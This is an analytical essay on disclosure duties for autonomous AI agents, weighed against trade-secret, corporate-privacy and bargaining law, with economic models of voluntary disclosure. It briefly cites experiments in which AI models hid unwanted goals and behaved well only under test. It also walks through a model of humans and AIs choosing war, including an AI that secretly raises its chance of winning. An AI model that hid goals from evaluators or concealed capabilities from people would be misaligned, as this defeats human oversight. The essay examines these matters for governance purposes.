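# Transparency obligations for autonomous AI systems and the protection of commercial secrets

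## AI agents, what can be disclosed about them, and who would receive it

An AI agent, or autonomous AI system, is software that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and buy supplies. Because agents take actions, the firms that trade with them, the people affected by their decisions and the authorities that regulate the markets they enter all have an interest in knowing what they are and how they work. Governments have responded with transparency obligations, which are legal duties to give specified information to a specified recipient. The firms that build and use agents want to keep some of this information from rivals and trading partners, and trade-secret law often allows them to.

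### What makes a system an agent

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and shows that it persists among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own process and use of tools. A law needs a more precise definition than either, because it must be clear whether the transparency duty applies to a given system.

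*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes four properties of agency, each a matter of degree. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim that the system pursues directly to a large objective that it must split into subgoals, which it then has to order and balance against one another. Efficacy is the power to change the system's surroundings. A financial adviser that executes trades has more of it than one that recommends them. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

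*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied similar criteria when selecting 30 widely used agents to catalogue. A system had to at least share the planning and execution of a task with its user. It also had to make three or more tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a search engine) without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools, be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. The exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they exclude chatbots that only converse.

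Efficacy matters most for disclosure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can produce very different agents, depending on each agent's tools and environment. A developer could therefore publish everything about a model without telling a supplier or regulator what a particular agent can do with it.

### A purchasing agent and its level of autonomy

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer of electric pumps uses an agent to buy components from several dozen suppliers. The manufacturer gives it a budget of $2 million a quarter and a maximum price for each part, such as $50 for one motor controller. The agent can read the firm's stock records, production schedule and past contracts. It can write to suppliers and place orders. It can also start sub-agents, which are AI agents that each handle part of the job, such as negotiating with one supplier.

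PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts while their owners work out how much authority to give them. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-software firm Lio, described one approach in an interview that 鲍 reported in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Lio's customers begin by approving every round of a negotiation. As they come to trust the agent, they let it settle purchases of thousands of dollars on its own, then tens and hundreds of thousands, though engineers stay involved in the largest contracts. Keil has a commercial interest in this account, but a cautious firm might well proceed this way.

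*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy according to the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | The purchasing agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | An employee negotiates and asks the agent to summarise a quote |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The employee handles the main suppliers and the agent the rest |
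| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent negotiates, and asks whether speed matters more than price |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it or an action needs consent | The agent seeks approval for orders above $100,000 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch and switch it off | The agent does all the buying; the employee reads the log |

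The manufacturer in the example has chosen level 4. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one whose only tool is a calculator run unattended for weeks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and applies stricter controls to the higher ones.

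However, a level describes a configuration, and one product may allow several. Staufer and colleagues placed turn-based chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for their users, at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, an employee sets up the agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a changed database entry is enough to start it. If a vendor discloses "level 2" for such a platform, that may be accurate only for the set-up stage.

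### Who builds it, who runs it and who deals with it

A developer builds the model or the agent, and an agent may have more than one developer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts both the firm that trains the model and the firm that adds the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory and tool connections that help a model pursue goals. For the pump manufacturer, these might be an AI laboratory and a software vendor. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work, here the manufacturer. Usage varies, and Chan and colleagues reserve the word for whoever operates the system and serves it to users, which could be the vendor.

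The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. The manufacturer is both the deployer and the principal of its own agent, but when a travel site runs an agent that books flights for a customer, the site is the deployer and the traveller is the principal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the idea from economics and the common law of agency, which both deal with the problems that arise when one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. Kolt asks what an agent owes a user who tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, including whether it must report what it is doing and whether it may hand work to other agents. Principals therefore need information too, but they can often bargain for it by contract, which outsiders usually cannot.

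A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with, such as a supplier, a website or a supplier's own agent. An affected person, such as an employee of a supplier that loses the pump contract, bears the consequences of the agent's actions but may never deal with it.

When the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent, it becomes that sub-agent's user under Feng and colleagues' definition, which allows a user to be an AI. The manufacturer is still the principal of both, but it may not know how many sub-agents it has. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

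Each of these parties has only part of the information about an agent. Staufer and colleagues cite HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. A supplier sees only the requests that reach its website. If a legislature places a disclosure duty on the wrong party, the disclosure will therefore be incomplete, even if that party is willing to comply.

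### Kinds of information and kinds of recipient

Disclosure about an agent can concern four things:

- **Identity:** that an AI agent is acting, which one it is, and who answers for it.
- **Capabilities:** what the agent can do, how reliably, and what tests have found.
- **Resources:** the computing power, money, data and access at its disposal.
- **Decision processes:** its instructions, the criteria it applies, its activity log (the stored record of its inputs, actions and approvals), and any reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an action.

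This division is rough. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items for each agent under six headings, several of which span two of these kinds of information. Other information fits none of the kinds well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names four areas in which AI companies tell the public too little: how they acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. Those effects are not a property of the system, so someone has to assemble information about them from what many deployers and affected people see.

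Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They prefer the word to "transparency" mainly because they think regulators use it more. In ordinary use, transparency is the broader term because it also covers facts about systems that nobody has yet put to use. Chan and colleagues distinguish both from explainability, which is whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. The manufacturer can hand over the complete log of a negotiation, and the developer every number inside the model, without either of them knowing why the agent dropped one supplier and kept another. A legislature can compel firms to disclose what they know, but that may not include an explanation of the agent's choice.

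The recipients are the public, the counterparty, the affected person, the regulator and the auditor. A disclosure duty must name both the information and the recipient, so transparency is not a single quantity. Suppose a law treats each of the four kinds of information as a block. For each block, it can order publication, which reaches everybody, or disclosure to any combination of the other four recipients, including none. That makes 1 + 2⁴ = 17 options per block and 17⁴ = 83,521 possible laws, even without varying the level of detail. One law is clearly more transparent than another only if every recipient learns at least as much under it. Most pairs of laws fail that test. For example, a rule that makes the manufacturer tell suppliers they are dealing with an AI agent cannot be ranked against one that makes it show a competition authority its price limits.

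California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 also requires disclosures, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the government's public reports. Much of the dispute over openness and secrecy is about who receives the information. If a manufacturer's AI agent may pay a supplier up to $50, an auditor under a duty of confidence can see that limit with little harm to the manufacturer, but a supplier who sees it has no reason to offer $42.

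### What counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), which applies to federal trade-secret crimes and lawsuits, sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions: the information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and reasonable steps must have been taken to keep it secret. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, also counts three elements in the American definition. The different counts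 matter little, because the American value condition already includes secrecy.

Almost any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, called the definition "very broad". Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a law blog's survey, lists algorithms, code, training data, model architecture, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). These make up most of an AI developer's product. The deployer has different secrets, such as the purchasing agent's working files. These hold the kinds of information mentioned in the preamble to the European Union's directive, including information on customers and suppliers, business plans and market strategies. The $50 maximum probably qualifies too. Since 2016 the American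 test has depended on what is known to people who could gain from the information, rather than to "the public", and a supplier could gain from knowing the maximum.

The European definition of a trade secret excludes trivial information and the ordinary skills that employees pick up at work. A firm must also be able to identify its secret. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013, the judge accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not identified any dataset or data-cleaning method that set it apart from its competitors, according to *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI*, a review of recent cases by the law firm Foley Hoag. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported in March that the law therefore stays in force while the suit proceeds. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* predicts much more litigation,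 including an appeal.

Secrecy is also easy to lose, especially when an agent communicates all day. Foley Hoag describes the claim of Rebecca Trinidad, who accused OpenAI of taking frameworks she had developed in conversation with ChatGPT. The court dismissed it in January 2026 because she had given the information to a company with no obligation to protect it. The manufacturer runs the same risk if its agent reveals price limits to a supplier or sends them through a service whose terms promise no confidentiality. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful in the United States, so a supplier who works out the $50 from the pattern of the agent's counter-offers has probably done nothing wrong.

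Trade-secret status does not by itself excuse a firm from a duty to disclose. The European directive does not override rules that require firms to reveal trade secrets to the public or to an authority, or any duty on the recipients to keep them confidential. In the United States, constitutional protection of property may limit disclosure requirements.

### What each recipient would want from the purchasing agent

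| Recipient | What it might want to know | What the manufacturer would want to hide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (counterparty) | Whether it is dealing with an AI agent, for which firm, and whether the agent can commit that firm to an order | Maximum prices, remaining budget, rival quotes, how urgently production needs the part |
| Employee of a rejected supplier (affected person) | Why the agent dropped the supplier, and who can correct a mistake | The scoring rule and other suppliers' terms |
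| Regulator | What the agent can do without approval; whether it coordinates prices with other agents; the log after an incident | Files unrelated to the inquiry, and secrets that the regulator might later publish |
| Auditor | Instructions, full logs, access permissions, every sub-agent | Anything the auditor could carry to another client |
| Public, including rivals | That the firm uses such agents, for what, and with what failures | Supplier list, volumes, prices paid, the agent's instructions |

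Even the narrowest of these requests can expose the limit on what an agent may approve. A supplier has good reason to ask whether the agent may sign an order for $120,000. From an honest answer, the supplier learns that a human must approve it, and a few similar questions would be enough to find the $100,000 threshold. The supplier could then offer two orders of $60,000, which the agent could sign without human approval.

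## Privacy rights of people, companies and AI agents

A human buyer at the pump manufacturer could refuse to tell a supplier how large an order she may sign, because contract law lets negotiators keep most of their position to themselves. She also has a private life that neither the supplier nor the government may search at will. The manufacturer can withhold its bargaining position too, but its right to privacy is much weaker than hers. An AI agent has no legal rights, so any secrecy around it must be justified by the rights of a person or company, or by an argument for giving AI systems rights they now lack.

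### Why people have privacy

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Public authorities may interfere only if the law allows it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as preventing crime. Article 7 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats this right. Article 8 of the Charter adds protection of personal data, including a person's right to see data held about them and have it corrected.

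The United States Constitution has no general privacy clause. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and requires warrants to be based on probable cause and to describe what the officers are looking for. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case.

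Lawyers and philosophers usually defend privacy rights on three grounds. The first is dignity, because exposure can humiliate people and reduce them to objects of study. The second is autonomy. Germany's Constitutional Court argued in its 1983 census judgment that people who cannot tell what others know about them will avoid lawful conduct, such as joining a protest, that somebody might later hold against them. The third is freedom of thought. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict how people act on their beliefs but not which beliefs they hold. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, largely because it thought governments should not control what people think.

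All three arguments assume someone who can feel shame, change plans out of fear or form a belief. This is why privacy law has had trouble with companies, and it is also the main obstacle to claiming privacy for software.

### The weaker position of companies

In 1905 a grand jury ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company, to testify and bring company papers to an antitrust investigation. A statute gave Hale personal immunity from prosecution, so his answers could not incriminate him. He tried to refuse on the company's behalf, but the Supreme Court rejected this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). It reasoned that individuals have rights older than the state and don't have to tell it about their business if doing so might incriminate them. But a state creates a corporation and gives it privileges, so the state may check how the corporation uses them. There was also a practical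 reason, since usually only a company's own agents and employees can prove an illegal agreement between companies. If they could all refuse to speak, the antitrust law would be unenforceable.

The Court held that the Fourth Amendment still protects companies from sweeping demands for documents. The order to Hale demanded all the company's correspondence with six other firms, and every letter that more than a dozen firms had sent it since its founding. The Court considered this as bad as a general search warrant.

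Later courts extended the rule to bodies that no state had chartered. They applied it to labour unions in 1944, reasoning that a union's records reflect the group's interests rather than any member's private ones. In 1974 they applied it to a three-person law firm. A Justice Department brief (2019) describes a trial court applying it to limited liability companies. The Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) shows how much can depend on legal form. Randy Braswell traded in equipment, land and timber under his own name for 15 years and then incorporated. His wife and mother sat on the board but had no authority over the business. When a grand jury demanded the records, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him.

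Even a sole trader cannot claim the privilege for the contents of such records. However, producing them can amount to testimony, because the trader thereby admits that they exist, that he has them and that they are genuine. Braswell could have made that argument if he had never incorporated, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that he could not because he held the records as the company's representative. In return, the government could not tell a jury that Braswell personally had produced them. *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) reports that federal appeal courts disagree on whether the doctrine covers people who have left the company.

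The leading American case on reports to regulators is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to explain in detail how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Court held that companies "can claim no equality with individuals" in the right to privacy, because they affect society collectively and owe their status to public favour. A demand for information is lawful if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

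Companies fared no better under freedom-of-information law. The Federal Communications Commission investigated AT&T for overbilling the government, and the company paid $500,000 (*AT&T Inc v. FCC*, appeal court opinion). CompTel, a trade association, asked for the file. The Commission agreed to withhold trade secrets and some details about individuals, but AT&T wanted more withheld, arguing that disclosure would invade its own "personal privacy". The Supreme Court ruled against AT&T by eight votes to none (SCOTUSblog), reasoning that the phrase suggests human concerns and not those of an entity like AT&T (CBS News). The Court also noted that a separate exemption, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, clearly does cover corporations (Supreme Court, 2011). The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) cautioned that the decision may affect only the one statutory exemption. Even so, it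 is consistent with the older cases in that American companies can protect valuable information from disclosure but have little protection from embarrassment.

European law gives companies more protection. In 1985 French competition officials raided 56 road-building firms without a judge's warrant and took thousands of documents. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the raids had violated Article 8, under which a company's offices can count as its "home". The judges accepted that a state might have wider powers over business premises than over a person's house. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the European Union's Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents but need not give answers that admit an infringement.

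The European Court of Human Rights protected a road-building company because officials who can enter any office without a judge's approval have too much power, not because it thought the company had feelings. That argument would apply equally to a raid on the servers that run a firm's AI agents, regardless of what the agents are.

### What a bargainer may keep secret

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) that a buyer need not share news that would raise the price, but that neither side may say or do anything to mislead the other. In February 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had made peace, which would end the British blockade and raise the price of tobacco. Before the news spread, he bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm, and said nothing when the seller asked whether he knew of anything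 that might affect the price. The price soon rose by 30 to 50 percent. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had misled the seller.

Bargainers may therefore stay silent but may not lie, although in practice they have some room to bluff about price. The American Bar Association's ethics rules for lawyers treat most statements about an acceptable price as posturing, not as statements of fact. Few courts would object if the purchasing agent told a supplier that $45 is too much, but the supplier may have a claim for fraud if the agent invents a rival quote of $41.

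Anthony Kronman's 1978 article *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* gives the best-known economic argument for letting a party to a contract withhold information. Suppose a mining company pays for surveys and finds ore under a farm. If it must tell the farmer before buying, the farmer will raise the price to match, and the company will have paid for surveys that benefit someone else. Companies would then do fewer surveys and find less ore. Kronman concluded that people should be able to keep information to themselves if they acquired it deliberately. Someone who overhears information on a bus has spent nothing to get it, so a duty to disclose it would discourage very little.

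A common objection to Kronman's argument is that some information enriches its holder without benefiting society. Organ's news was about to become public anyway. Learning it a few hours early produced no extra tobacco and mostly moved money from Laidlaw to Organ. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point about foreknowledge in general in 1971. Kronman's defenders can answer that goods go to better uses when prices adjust sooner, but the benefit is small when prices adjust only a few hours sooner.

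The argument supports letting the purchasing agent withhold a demand forecast that the manufacturer paid to produce. It is weaker when an agent collects the same information from public filings for a few cents, since that requires hardly any incentive. The manufacturer could reply that it paid for the agent, and that a duty to reveal the agent's findings would make the agent less worth buying. The $50 price limit is a fact about the manufacturer rather than the motor controller, and the case for hiding it rests on the manufacturer's bargaining position rather than the cost of research.

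### Acting for an undisclosed principal

Under the common law of agency, a human agent may also conceal that she is acting for someone else. A manufacturer's buyer, for example, can order components in her own name, and the manufacturer can still enforce the contract. Walt Disney's company bought land in Florida through front companies in the 1960s because the owners would have asked for more if they had known who was buying.

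The rule has limits. The contract can exclude hidden principals, and the supplier can usually cancel if the buyer falsely denies acting for someone else and either she or the manufacturer knows that the supplier would never have dealt with the manufacturer. The supplier can also sue the buyer if the manufacturer never appears, because a buyer who hides her principal is personally bound by the contract.

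An AI agent cannot provide that safeguard. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, and AI systems are not legal persons. They are their makers' property (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*) and have no money of their own. A supplier who cannot find the firm behind an AI agent therefore has nobody to sue. If the manufacturer wants to stay hidden, it can deal with the supplier through a human broker or another company, which can accept liability whether or not it uses AI to negotiate. Registers of AI agents, and companies formed around those agents, might one day fill the same role.

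The rule covers only the identity of the principal. Judges developed it for human agents and never had to decide whether an agent could conceal that it was a machine. A firm that wants its AI agent to pass as a person needs some other justification.

### Roles that carry a duty to disclose

Some people must disclose more because of the work they do. Trustees must give beneficiaries the information they need to protect their interests. Doctors must warn of risks that a reasonable patient would consider important, a standard that a federal appeals court set in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A 1978 ethics law requires senior American officials to publish details of their finances so that voters and journalists can look for conflicts of interest.

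People have a duty to be open when others depend on their judgment or are subject to their power, and cannot easily check what they do. The duty covers only what is relevant to their role. A surgeon must explain the risks of an operation but can keep her medical history private unless it affects her ability to operate. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that recommends investments or decides claims for public benefits should be more open than one that negotiates the price of motor controllers. The people affected may have a separate right to an explanation.

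These roles also require secrecy. A lawyer must keep clients informed and must not reveal their confidences to the opposing side. If the law treated the purchasing agent like a loyal human employee, the agent would have to tell the manufacturer about every sub-agent it had started and every favour a supplier had offered it. It would also have to keep the $50 limit secret from the supplier. More disclosure by agents in positions of trust would often mean more disclosure to the principal and none to the counterparty.

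### Privacy that belongs to users and owners

Inspecting an agent can invade the privacy of people whose information it holds, and this is the easiest privacy claim to defend. An agent that books medical appointments holds a patient's diagnosis. One that answers a manager's email has messages from employees who never agreed to its use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a particular danger when agents move between personal and professional settings, because information that is harmless in one may be harmful in the other. It finds that the European Union's AI Act does not deal with this adequately.

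Any privacy an AI agent derives from a person or firm can be no stronger than that person's or firm's own rights. *Hale v. Henkel* held that agents cannot refuse to testify because their answers would incriminate a principal, even if the principal is an individual. If a human purchasing manager cannot protect a manufacturer in this way, software probably cannot either. A sole trader who runs her own AI agent could argue that producing its logs would itself be testimony, as Braswell could have argued about his business records before he incorporated. If she sets up a company to own the agent, she probably loses that argument, even though the software and logs are the same.

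Personal data in an AI agent's log usually justifies removing names or restricting who can read the log, which courts and regulators already know how to do, but it doesn't usually justify refusing inspection. Otherwise, a firm could give its agent a little personal data, mix it with everything else and cite its customers' privacy to block any inspection. Nor does personal data in a log justify hiding that an AI agent is acting.

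### Privacy for the agent itself

A bolder argument is that an AI system could deserve privacy for its own sake. Some philosophers think AI systems may soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. If any do, there would be moral reasons to spare them the worst kinds of treatment. In the terms of *Hale v. Henkel*, a privacy right based on moral status would resemble individuals' rights, which the state recognises but does not create, and legislators could not simply trade it away for convenience.

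Privacy would not necessarily be among those rights. Salib and Goldstein observe that if AI systems do not value privacy for its own sake, denying it to them does less harm. An agent might have an interest in avoiding pain or continuing to exist but not mind who reads its files. Researchers who want to know whether a system can suffer would have to examine its internal states, because its words may only imitate what people write about suffering. A strict right to privacy would prevent this examination, even though the results could provide grounds for granting the right.

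A rule modeled on medical privacy could avoid that problem. Doctors examine unconscious patients for the patients' own good but cannot publish what they find. Inspectors could similarly be allowed to examine an AI system, with limits on what they do with the results. A defender of AI privacy might object that developers inspect systems largely in order to retrain those with unwanted goals. If the system has moral status, that seems closer to punishing someone for their thoughts than to a medical examination. This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to the retraining. A ban on reading the system's internal states would be an indirect way to prevent retraining, and it would also stop inspectors from finding a dangerous plan.

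Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights for a different reason, which is to keep humans safe. They consider future systems that are about as capable as people and have goals their makers did not intend. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 units of value. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein think that rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm would change this, because long-term trade would become worth more to both sides than victory.

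They do not extend the argument to privacy, because an AI system with comprehensive privacy rights could develop new capabilities in secret. This secrecy could also make war more likely, since wars tend to start when the two sides disagree about who would win. In their example of the room for compromise, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 percent of the resources to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives them more than that.

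Extending their example, suppose the AI has secretly raised its chance of winning to 80 percent. War is then worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 percent to it. The humans still believe the odds are even and will concede at most 60 percent, so the AI does better by fighting. If the humans knew the true odds, they would value war at only 16 percent, and any split that gave the AI between 64 and 84 percent would leave both sides better off than fighting. Secrecy about the AI's capabilities therefore leads to a war that a bargain could have prevented.

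Openness helps only after trade or some other arrangement has made a settlement worth keeping. In the original attack-or-ignore game, better information would change nothing, since each side attacks regardless. An AI that had to reveal everything to everyone, including the lowest price it would accept, also could not trade on good terms, so it would gain less from peace. The safety argument for contract rights thus seems to require that AI systems keep some commercial secrets from their counterparties.

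Salib and Goldstein reject comprehensive privacy rights for AIs, but not every kind of confidentiality. They suggest that AIs with legal rights should have duties like those of public companies. Such systems might have to tell regulators how much computing power they used for each task, or hand over copies of their weights. Their rights would then be like those *Hale v. Henkel* described for corporations, which receive certain privileges from the state and in return must let it examine how they use them.

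### Reading a mind, auditing a firm or testing a product

Inspectors can study an agent by reading its logs and reasoning traces, examining the numbers inside the model, or running a copy of it on invented tasks. Reading the traces can seem like mind-reading, since they are in ordinary language and may contain a plan before the agent acts on it. Human thought is usually protected because people under surveillance become cautious, and a free society loses ideas as a result. But if an AI agent acts differently when it detects a test, inspectors have more reason to look inside it. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models hid unwanted goals during safety evaluations and seemed well-behaved only while under test.

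Officials who read an AI assistant's memory can intrude on the user's mental privacy. Someone who confides in an assistant every evening may tell it things that no friend or doctor knows. Its memory then contains that person's thoughts, often in their own words, and an official who reads it learns much of what a diary would reveal. The user's freedom of thought is a strong reason to restrict such reading, even if the assistant has no mind.

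An audit is a closer comparison for the purchasing agent. Its logs are business records of the kind that companies have had to produce since 1906. But inspecting an agent can reveal more than auditing a firm. An auditor can read a human buyer's emails but cannot make her negotiate the same contract a thousand times. An inspector with a copy of the agent can offer it motor controllers at $49, $50 and $51, see where it refuses, and discover a price limit that may not appear in any document. A rule to protect such secrets would have to restrict which experiments an inspector may run, as well as which documents the inspector may read.

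In *Morton Salt*, one of the companies feared that if the government could demand reports, it could also make car manufacturers submit actual cars. The Court replied that the limits on the government's power would stop it well short of that. Demanding a copy of a model's weights is much more like demanding a car than a description of one, which suggests that a regulator would need clearer authority to demand weights than to demand an ordinary report.

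Product testing would seem to avoid these difficulties, because products have no privacy to invade. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach, with pre-sale assessments modelled on product-safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it suits agents badly, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and that its risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. They describe a small office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's own offices than the first attempt, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test at the developer's offices would have misled customers.

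Supporters of product testing can reply that regulators could monitor agents after approval, as they already do with medicines and aircraft. That is probably right, but the monitoring would be more intrusive. To watch an agent at work, an inspector has to see its conversations with users and suppliers. A single reasoning trace might include details of an employee's illness, the firm's price limit and the error the inspector is looking for.

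## What disclosure costs a firm and when firms disclose without being forced

Firms disclose much about their products without being legally required to. For example, a vendor whose AI purchasing agent saves customers money will usually advertise the savings. Before a legislature imposes a transparency obligation, it therefore needs to know what firms would disclose anyway and why they withhold the rest. Economists have studied both questions since around 1980, mostly with simple models of a seller who knows more than the buyer.

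### Why buyers distrust silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller is not allowed to lie, but can say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six". Buyers will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they will assume a box is empty if the seller says nothing, so the seller can do no better than state the true number.

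Economists call this unravelling, because one group of sellers after another finds that it does better by disclosing. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 report their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has an average of 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by reporting. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 report too, and so on down to the bottom.

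The result holds without competition, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with him before and never will again, but it requires buyers to notice when information is missing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can hide any piece of data about a product but cannot falsify it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the salesman reveals everything. A manufacturer comparing purchasing agents will notice if one vendor gives no figure for savings, but it may never think to ask how often the agent obeys instructions that a supplier has hidden in an email. Grossman allows that a disclosure law could help when buyers do not know what to ask.

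Grossman argues that warranties can replace disclosure when a quality is too hard to prove in advance. A vendor who cannot prove that its agent is careful could promise to pay for any order the agent places without authority. If the vendor refused, buyers would draw the same conclusion as they do from an unlabelled box. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer such guarantees more often.

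On this theory, a disclosure law is unnecessary wherever disclosure is free. The law may also do harm, because a seller who fears a lawsuit over any omitted fact will overwhelm buyers with irrelevant information. But Grossman told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theory fails when disclosure is costly.

Unravelling seems to fail for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies usually limit what they share about their training data. If unravelling worked here, customers would assume the worst about undisclosed data, so every developer with respectable data would describe it. According to the report, developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding information, including intellectual property, competitive advantage and security.

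### How a cost of disclosure keeps firms quiet

A proprietary cost is the profit a firm loses because a disclosure helps its competitors or counterparties. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* similarly defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. An AI developer might bear such a cost if a rival copied its training methods or trained a model on its disclosed reasoning traces, a practice called distillation.

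Robert Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the theory in 1983. Suppose that the quality of vendors' agents is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and that disclosure costs a vendor *c*. A vendor of quality *x* who discloses keeps *x* − *c*. A silent vendor receives the average quality of all the silent vendors. Let *t* be the quality at which a vendor is indifferent. Everyone below *t* keeps quiet, so the silent vendors average *t*/2, and

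*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 0.1, the worst 20 percent of vendors stay silent and receive 0.1 each. A vendor of quality 0.15 is better than buyers assume, but would keep only 0.05 if it proved this. If disclosure costs 0.3, 60 percent stay silent. Buyers then learn much less from silence, because the silent vendors' agents range from nearly worthless to better than average. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no vendor gains from disclosing, because even the best would keep at most 0.5, which is what buyers pay when they know nothing about quality.

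Vendors as a group would earn more if nobody disclosed. The average price is 0.5 whether or not they disclose, because good vendors gain from disclosure what bad vendors lose. Disclosure costs 0.1 and four-fifths of vendors disclose, so the average vendor ends up with 0.42. If the 0.1 pays for an inspector, it is a cost to society too. But if it is profit lost to a rival who learned something useful, disclosure may benefit others, as Smith points out.

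The model is often criticised for assuming that every vendor faces the same disclosure cost. In practice, the cost depends on how rivals react. If a firm reveals that it has cut its production costs, competitors may produce less, so it has good reason to announce the cut. If it reveals that demand is strong, competitors may produce more or enter the market. By this logic, AI vendors should be willing to publicise a high test score that might discourage rivals, but reluctant to discuss profitable customers or methods that others could copy. Vendors' secrecy about training data fits this pattern.

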